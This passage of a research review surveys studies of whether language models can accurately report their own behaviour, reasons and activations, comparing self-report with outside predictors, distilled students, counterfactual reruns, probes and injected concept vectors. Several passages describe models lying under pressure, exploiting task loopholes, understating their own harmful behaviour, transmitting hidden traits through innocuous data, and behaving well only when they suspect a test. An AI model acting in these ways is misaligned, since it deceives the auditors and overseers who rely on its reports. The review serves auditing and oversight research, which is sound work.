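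Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine evaluations to measure how often models give in to pushback, exploit loopholes in a task, lie under pressure or behave in similar ways. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28.

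Each model also received a record of its measured behaviour in other situations, and an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, received the same record. The models' predictions correlated with their own behaviour at 0.19, and the analyst's predictions did so at 0.28. A simple average of how other models behaved reached 0.53 without any input from the model being predicted.

The average does well partly because models behave alike. On questions of capability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could explain little. But on some evaluations of customer-service agents following company policy, the figure was about 97%, and the models' self-descriptions were still poor, possibly because long tasks are hard for anyone to forecast. The one consistent effect of the wording "you" was that models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage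 points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour helped it describe that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single forward pass can contain the answer to one prompt but not a rate across hundreds of situations. A model asked how often it lies may therefore have no such rate to look up.

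### Do a model's explanations help predict it?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) reports better results for self-explanation. A target model answers a question, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has heart disease, and explains its answer. A separate predictor model then guesses how the target will answer for another patient who differs in one or two characteristics, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation describes how the target decides, the predictor should guess more accurately with it.

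The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of a predictor's errors that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it removes a third of the errors, so the NSG is about 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, self-explanations had an NSG of between 11% and 37%.

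To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. They compared the three best models in each family:

| Target's family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other families' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
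| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, self-explanations were better than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones. Some target models wrote private reasoning that could have informed their explanations, but the Gemma models did not and still had an advantage. This is the best evidence here that a model's account of its reasons contains something specific to that model.

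The advantage is small, though. An explanation from an unrelated model provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the target's own, depending on the model family. The outside explainers saw only one of the target's answers and were not trained on others, so Mayne and colleagues did not compare self-explanation with explanation by a model trained to imitate the target. Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicted wrongly after reading the target's explanation. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

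### Random preferences and the outsider's regression

The target's true reasons are unknown in most of these experiments. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by giving models reasons of the researchers' own choosing. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character picked the option with the higher total:

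score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, and each w is the character's weight for that attribute. These decision weights are separate from the model's own weights.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never mentioned the decision weights, and the weights were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had largely worked.

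In separate conversations that contained none of their choices, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with close to zero for the same models without the training. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The models' reports also improved for new characters, whose preferences the researchers had not trained.

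So the models could accurately describe something about how they were choosing without observing themselves choose. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether this was introspection, since learning the preferences might also have taught the models to describe them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a similar possibility, that the reports draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring the decision as it happens.

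The researchers checked the models' reports against a regression fitted to the models' choices, which an auditor or anyone else who can sample those choices could also fit. By this measure, a self-report can at best match the outsider's estimate, and even after training the reports fell well short of that. Someone who had seen only one of the choices would do much worse, because a single choice between two flats gives little information about five separate weights.

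Regression needs a list of attributes to test. The researchers had one because they wrote the choices, but an auditor studying ordinary conversations may not know what to include. A model's self-reports could suggest attributes, but this experiment didn't test that because the researchers gave the models the list too.

### What a student takes from its teacher

Developers often train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) to get similar performance from a cheaper model. This is called distillation. If the teacher is the model being audited, a good student can stand in for it, so an auditor could also question the student about itself.

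A student model can pick up more than its training data appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They had a teacher model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to share the preference.

A model trained on another model's outputs picks up much more of that model's behaviour when both started as the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The student that started as the same Qwen model then named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none before training.

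Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated different senses of "the same model" using small Pythia models, some of which share initial random weights and some of which read their training data in the same order. They counted a student as having clearly picked up the trait, a favourite animal, if it gave that animal a higher probability than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers did.

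| What teacher and student shared | Students that clearly picked up the trait | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require the teacher and student to share initial weights, but it is far stronger when they do. In OLMo, a second family of models, sharing initial weights mattered less, and only students identical to the teacher showed noticeably stronger transfer than the others.

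Abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to general instructions, and training on those answers raised a Qwen student's letter-counting accuracy by 16.8 percentage points. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on the letter-counting teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for a Nemotron trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's activations, and this direction leaves traces in unrelated text. The traces mostly fit the teacher's internal arrangement, so a student with a different arrangement can't make much use of them.

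This may partly explain why Binder and colleagues' imitators stopped improving with more data, though none of these studies tested the connection. It gives an auditor with the weights another advantage, since only someone who has the target's starting model can build a student from it.

A student model can match its teacher's results by different methods. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but even its successful attempts shared only about a fifth of the teacher's patterns of tool use. If both models accurately described how they had fixed the same bug, their descriptions could well differ.

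### Does the student also copy the self-reports?

Some evidence suggests that a student model trained on a teacher model's behaviour can match the teacher's access to its own states, at least for simple traits. Researchers usually detect subliminal learning by asking the student about itself. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), for example, uses the question "What's your favorite color?" The student's answer is a self-report that it never saw the teacher give. But the answer is the only evidence of the preference, so it can't be checked against any separate behaviour.

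Plunkett and colleagues' experiment tests this if we treat the invented characters as teachers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same choices, without seeing reports of the weights behind those choices, and both could then report the weights with similar accuracy. Naphade and colleagues also found, on a smaller scale, that learning a behaviour brought some ability to describe it. After they trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses with arbitrary words, it became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" without training on that question.

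Students can also learn a model's self-reports directly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-14B to state how confident they were, using different sources for the confidence scores. A student trained on the original model's statements reproduced its overconfidence. Where the original's stated confidence most exceeded a probe's estimate, this student differed from the probe by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a student trained on the probe's estimates stayed within 0.16.

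None of these studies directly tests whether an accurate student gives the same self-reports as its teacher. To test this with the professor's hint, researchers could train a student only on the teacher's answers, with and without hints, leaving out anything the teacher wrote about its reasons. Once the student reacted to hints as the teacher does, they would ask both models whether the professor had influenced each new answer, and check the replies with reruns. If the teacher's replies were more accurate, that would suggest it used something the student had not learned from its answers. If both models were equally accurate and made the same mistakes, the auditor could learn as much by questioning the student.

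## Rerunning the model instead of asking it

An imitator has to learn the target's behaviour from examples. An auditor who holds the weights can run the target itself, either on the recorded text (a replay) or on an edited version (a counterfactual rerun).

### What a replay needs

A model writing a reply has to run once for every token, because each pass needs the token before it. In a replay the tokens already exist, so the auditor can feed the prompt and reply together through a copy of the model in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), a study of how customers can check that a company is running the model it advertises, explains that this pass gives the activations at every position.

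Besides the weights, the auditor needs:

- the complete transcript, including hidden instructions, attached documents and unshown reasoning;
- the outputs of any tools, since the same web search may return different pages a week later;
- the exact version of the model, which providers may change without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns;
- the numerical precision, because a provider may round the weights or the key-value cache to fewer digits to save memory.

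The auditor needs the sampling settings, such as the temperature and random seed, only to check that the model produced the transcript or to generate new answers under the same conditions.

Even a complete record may not be enough to rerun a mixture-of-experts model exactly. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and some systems limit how many tokens each sub-network can take at once. In those systems, one user's activations can depend partly on what other users sent at the same moment.

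### How far reruns drift apart

Even a rerun with the right settings can differ slightly from the original because of rounding. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, gives different totals depending on the order. When a model runs, the order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on four small models, using 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. They used greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time. In bfloat16, one model's score on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, that variation disappeared. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on the first run,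 but on another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

This is a bigger problem when an auditor generates a new answer than when they replay a recorded one. In a replay, every pass starts from the recorded tokens, whatever the copy would have picked, so a tiny difference can't change the text that follows. When Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues replayed recorded outputs with the original random seed, the copy's choice matched the recorded token more than 98% of the time.

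They also propose a way to check a replay against the original run. While the model is running, the provider multiplies its activations, a, by a fixed random matrix, P, and saves the much shorter list of numbers that results. The auditor does the same with the replayed activations, â, and measures the distance between the two lists:

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Rounding differences give a small distance, and a different model gives a large one. In tests, two tokens were almost always enough to detect that a provider had rounded the weights to 4 bits. A match shows that the claimed model produces these activations when it reads this text, but not that the model wrote the text, because a provider could run any text through the model and save the activations.

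### When someone has altered the activations

Replaying the text recomputes the activations from the text alone, so it misses any change that someone made directly to them during the original run. Researchers sometimes make such changes, for example by adding a pattern of numbers that represents a particular concept. The live model might register the change, though. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites evidence that models can report concepts injected into their activations.

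This gives self-report a possible but narrow advantage over replay. Only someone who controls the running model can alter its activations, and that person can also keep a record. If the provider saved fingerprints of the altered activations, they should not match the replay. If the key-value cache is still in memory, an auditor can copy it, alterations included, and question the copy. The advantage matters most to an auditor who receives only the weights and a transcript from someone they don't trust. Even then, a strong alteration would probably produce some words that are very unlikely in the replay.

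### Taking out the professor's hint

A replay can recover the state in which the model answered B, but not what it would have answered if the professor had said nothing. That takes a counterfactual rerun, which measures the hint's effect as the difference between two rates:

effect = p(B with the hint) − p(B without the hint)

A handful of reruns will reveal only a large effect. With n answers under each condition, the standard error of the difference can be as large as √(1/(2n)), which is about 22 percentage points for 10 answers and 13 points for 30.

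Even exact rates may not show what happened in one conversation. Suppose the model answers B in 90% of runs with the hint and 40% without it. The hint has an effect, but up to 40 of every 90 B answers given with the hint might have been B without it. The auditor can say only that the hint probably made the difference to this answer.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran this kind of comparison on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using 12 types of hint. The six types used for training changed the model's answers to exam questions 35% of the time on average, and the six kept for testing changed them 16% of the time. A high rate of correct denials is therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that always denied being influenced would be right in most cases.

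Hase and Potts then trained the model to write reasoning that would let a second model predict how it would answer without the hint, and they checked those predictions against the reruns. The model's score rose by about 35 points on a measure that combines catching real influences with avoiding false alarms. For more general edits, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, prediction improved by only about 2 points. The training also failed to carry over to hints that argued against an option. Good reports about planted hints are therefore weak evidence that a model can explain its behaviour in ordinary use.

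### Looking for causes that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied counterfactual reruns to behaviour that arose without any planted hint. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. Sample: run the target 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
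2. Screen: have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour in the responses and write a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. Investigate: have an AI agent edit the prompt to test possible causes, collecting new responses after each edit and measuring how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify: have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

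In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second value. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

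The agent tried other edits as well:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the values "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each value does | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |

The surrounding script had little to do with the error, and even explaining the code explicitly helped only a little. The error was most common when the names suggested the limits of a range.

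Another case resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

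### Can activation readings predict a rerun?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used these investigations to test whether reading activations helps explain behaviour. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved by 15 or less. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

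Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the target's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

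| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls, or more activations per call, did not help Opus either. The tools also gave no benefit when the target was Qwen3-8B.

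The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit statement of the cause for only three.

The descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", a well-known streamer. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor's answer was that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

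This is good evidence against relying on these three tools to explain everyday behaviour. It is weaker evidence about activations, which may contain information that current tools miss. Similar tools have also done better at finding planted behaviours.

### Training a model to predict its own reruns

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict the results of edits to their own prompts. Each model was given one of its own transcripts and a claim about an edit, and learned to answer yes or no. On new claims, both models improved substantially and scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training.

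The training contained no planted hints, but it still helped the models predict whether removing a hint would change the answer. The researchers tested this on exam questions with five types of hint, including the professor's opinion. In every test case, the answer agreed with the hint.

| Who made the prediction | Real influences caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 99% | 99% |
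| Qwen3-8B after training | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on the same transcripts | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 on the same transcripts | 62% | 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly everything, so its high catch rate didn't show that it could detect real influences. Opus was the better judge overall for both models. Knowing the right answers may have helped it somewhat, because a model is more likely to stick with a correct answer. When the hint was a user's opinion about a personal dispute, trained Qwen3-8B did better than Opus, catching 82% of real influences with 9% false alarms, against 67% and 12% for Opus.

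To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each to predict its own behaviour and, separately, the other's. For each target, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples. The model trained to predict itself did not outperform the other model on either test set, which contained 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

Li and colleagues had found a self-advantage with the same two models in a hint experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues are not sure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that both models may still have been learning the target's general habits on such varied questions, and any private information would become useful only later.

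*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a much larger self-advantage. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate role, called the observer, and answer questions about its own conduct. Some of the training data came from the CHIVE method. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on five tests, such as spotting lies told under pressure. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647.

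However, those two imitators were surprisingly poor. GLM-5.3, an outside model that simply read the transcripts, averaged 0.828. On one test, which involved false statements such as a claim to have run code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and neither imitator got above 0.63, so the imitators were missing something that a good reader can see in the text. The comparison with GLM-5.3 is fairer, and it cuts the observer's lead to about 0.08. When both models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they scored almost the same, 0.823 and 0.822.

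### Who thinks of the edit?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the result of a rerun has little practical value, since anyone able to sample from the target can run the edit directly. The reruns supply the correct answers, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment, so self-report could be quicker than a rerun but not more reliable. Reruns are imperfect because people can carry out the same described edit in different ways. When a second agent repeated the edits from their descriptions, about 90% of the claims still held.

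But someone had to suspect that the names "max" and "min", or the order of the list, had caused the mistake before they could test this by rerunning the model. If a model could report why it had made a mistake, the auditor wouldn't have to search for possible causes.

Models have not been very good at this so far. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025) asked seven models to make predictions, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, and then to suggest a change that would reverse each one. With no limit on the size of the change, the suggestions for the income question worked 97% of the time, but they were often far larger than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but training newer ones on CHIVE's explanations has also given mixed results.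 Qwen3.5-397B improved from 59% to 68% accuracy at saying whether a hint had caused its answer, while Qwen3-8B did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained models' explanations were often confident but wrong, and these explanations made strong predictors less accurate.

An outside model may be able to supply the guess instead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had found the cause of a behaviour by reading activations. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Karvonen's team expects a leading model to rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get approximately the right answer.

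Four cases are not many, and CHIVE can't show how often guessing fails. It keeps an investigation only if the agent found a well-supported explanation, and it covers only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses. A rare behaviour with an obscure cause would not appear in its results.

### Questions with no clean edit

Some causes are difficult to test even once someone has thought of them. Suppose a model passes up a chance to do harm, and an auditor wonders whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test. If the model never mentioned this suspicion, the auditor has no sentence to delete before rerunning it. The auditor would have to make the scenario more realistic instead, which could change other things the model was responding to.

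Samuel Marks, one of the CHIVE researchers, discusses this problem in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study. He says it would be hard to build a convincing test in which a model had a chance to kill someone. He also describes answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, where the model may have information about the flaw but an auditor comparing outputs would see nothing wrong.

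In these cases the auditor can still ask the model, but can't use reruns to check its answer. An auditor with the weights can instead keep the prompt the same and change the activations. If suppressing the suspicion made the model behave worse, that would be evidence that the suspicion had mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues recommend experiments that modify the prompt or the activations to check claims about what a model believed. To suppress the suspicion, the auditor first has to find out how the activations encode it.

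## Reading activations with probes

The simplest way to find out how activations encode something is to train a linear probe, which takes the activations from one layer, usually at a single token, and returns a probability. For the professor's hint, that would be the probability that the hint changed the answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

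p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, a large positive total gives one near 100%, and a large negative total gives one near 0%. Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the target model's weights fixed.

### Training and testing a probe

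Real layers have thousands of activations per token, but three are enough for an example. Suppose that replaying a hinted question gives activations of 2, −1 and 0.5. The probe's weights so far are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, and its constant is −0.3. The total is:

(0.8 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.6

Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the probe gives a 65% probability that the hint changed the answer.

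To train the probe, the auditor needs a label, meaning the right answer, for each example. Counterfactual reruns can supply the labels here: 1 if deleting the hint changes the model's answer, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose this example has the label 1. A simple training rule then moves each weight in proportion to the error and to the activation:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + 0.1 × (label − p) × hᵢ

The error is about 0.35, so the weights become 0.87, 0.46 and −0.38. The constant follows the same rule, with 1 in place of the activation, and becomes −0.26. The probe now gives 69% for this example. The auditor repeats this over many examples until the predictions stop improving.

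A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples, so the auditor has to test it on examples it hasn't seen. It also helps to train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and test it too, because any success it has is luck. Some of the test examples should look different from the training examples, because otherwise a probe meant to detect the hint's influence may only have learned to detect the word "professor".

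### Whose activations does the auditor need?

A probe may pick up only what is in the text, such as how hard a question is. If so, the activations of any capable model that reads the same text should work as well as the target's.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They used three models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As each model read a question, they recorded its activations at the last token, before it began to answer. For each target model, they trained one probe on the target's own activations and others on the activations of other models reading the same question. They trained every probe to predict whether the target's answer would match the known correct one.

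On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Gemma's gave a small one on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general. The result fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that Llama and Qwen could predict each other's exam results about as well as their own.

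However, a tie can hide a real difference if the models answer mostly the same questions correctly. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. If Llama answers a question correctly, Gemma usually does too, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly will usually be right about Llama.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict whether Gemma would succeed and give the opposite answer for Llama. The table shows how much better probes scored on the target's own activations than on those of the best other model. Scores are AUROC averaged over layers, and the table includes a larger fourth model.

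| Target model | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Where the models disagreed, a target's own activations gave an advantage on facts but not on maths. This is probably because memorising a fact depends on the model's training, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem. The factual advantage was missing in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which would fit models retrieving facts in their middle layers.

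The advantage is small, and these questions are hard to predict from any activations. The published figures imply that probes on the target's own activations averaged an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA disagreements, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Ashuach and colleagues call this information "privileged knowledge", but it is privileged only relative to someone who has just another model's activations. An auditor who holds the target's weights can train the better probe, on the target's own activations, without asking the target anything. Self-reports would add something for this auditor only if they were sometimes right where the probe was wrong. The experiment didn't collect self-reports, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

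### Can a model report what a probe reads?

Li Ji-An and colleagues also used a probe to test self-report. They trained it on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for short statements about everyday conduct, some of which described wrongdoing. They then sorted the statements into two groups by the probe's score, showed the model examples from each group, and asked it to sort new statements. The model did this well, so it appears to have access to its own activations.

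Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel found a simpler explanation in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The probe had learned to separate wrongdoing from harmless conduct, which anyone can do by reading the statements. So they shuffled the labels and trained a new probe. It still gave every statement a definite score based on the activations, but the meaning of a statement no longer indicated its group. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the larger group.

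Ji-An's team had also grouped statements by the directions in which the model's activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these groups from the input embeddings alone, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The classifiers sorted the statements about as well as the model did, or better.

They found the same with a test of conflicting beliefs, in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, such as by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters measure how strongly the activations represent each answer, and the model has to say whether that strength falls in the low, middle or high group. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time for the answer it had learned and 54% for the false one. A classifier given only the embeddings of the two names in the prompt (here "France" and "Rome") scored 50%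 and 55%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

In all these cases, an observer who sees only the input text can do as well as the model. This doesn't prove that models can never report on their activations. The shuffled labels, for example, produce an arbitrary direction that training would not have taught the model to describe. But a test of self-report has to rule out the text as a source. *In-Context Neurofeedback* did this by making the model repeat one fixed sentence, and it found small effects.

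### Injected thoughts

Another way to rule out the text is to leave it alone and change the activations directly. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

1. Record the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a concept vector for bread.
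2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the concept vector to the residual stream while the model reads the question and answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no. But when Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 trials looked like successes.

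In another experiment, Lindsey made the model's reply begin with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore drew on its earlier activations and not just on the transcript. The experiment also shows that someone who can alter the activations can make the answer false.

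Like the test with the fixed sentence, these experiments give the model an advantage over someone who sees only the text, but not over the researcher who made the injections.

Noticing an injection and naming it may also be separate abilities. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. At the best layer for each task, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

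Qwen's correct guesses also came later in its answers, after an average of 15 to 43 words depending on the injected layer, compared with about 12 words for wrong guesses. When the researchers stopped injecting once the model began to answer, it reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially for injections in middle and late layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. It may then name bread only because the continuing injection makes it more likely to talk about bread.

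Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, 29% of its answers said it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes to the question about injected thoughts more often than that, so some of the effect remains, but part of it is a tendency to agree with strange questions while under injection.

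Singh and colleagues tested what triggers the remaining detections. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. They then gave the models three possible answers: an injection, a manipulated prompt, or neither. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered "neither". So these models often detected something odd but could not distinguish a manipulated prompt from a change to their activations. An auditor with the transcript could do so by reading the prompt.

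### Information the model does not report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compared self-reports with probes on the same kind of alteration. Ferrara altered activations at layer 16 in eight open-weight models while they worked on ordinary test questions, and asked each model whether its computation had changed. He also asked in sham trials, where he had changed nothing. None of the models answered reliably better than chance.

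Most of the data came from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes on the same layer detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Ferrara trained each probe on 144 examples and tested it on 48. To check how much of this could be luck, he retrained each probe 200 times with shuffled labels, and 95% of these retrained probes scored no higher than 62.5%. At the later layers he tested, closer to the output, probes made no errors on the 48 test examples.

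When asked whether anything had changed, Qwen almost always said no, but its confidence ratings contained some information about the alteration. It reported lower confidence after real alterations than after sham ones, and the ratings separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

The result is strong for Qwen2.5-7B and weaker for the rest. The comparison across all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, partly because some models rarely answered in a form that Ferrara could score. All eight were fairly small, with at most 15 billion weights, and his alterations didn't represent any concept. This may explain why Lindsey got better results from larger models, as did Lederman and Mahowald. Lindsey also found that Claude noticed random vectors less often than concept vectors.

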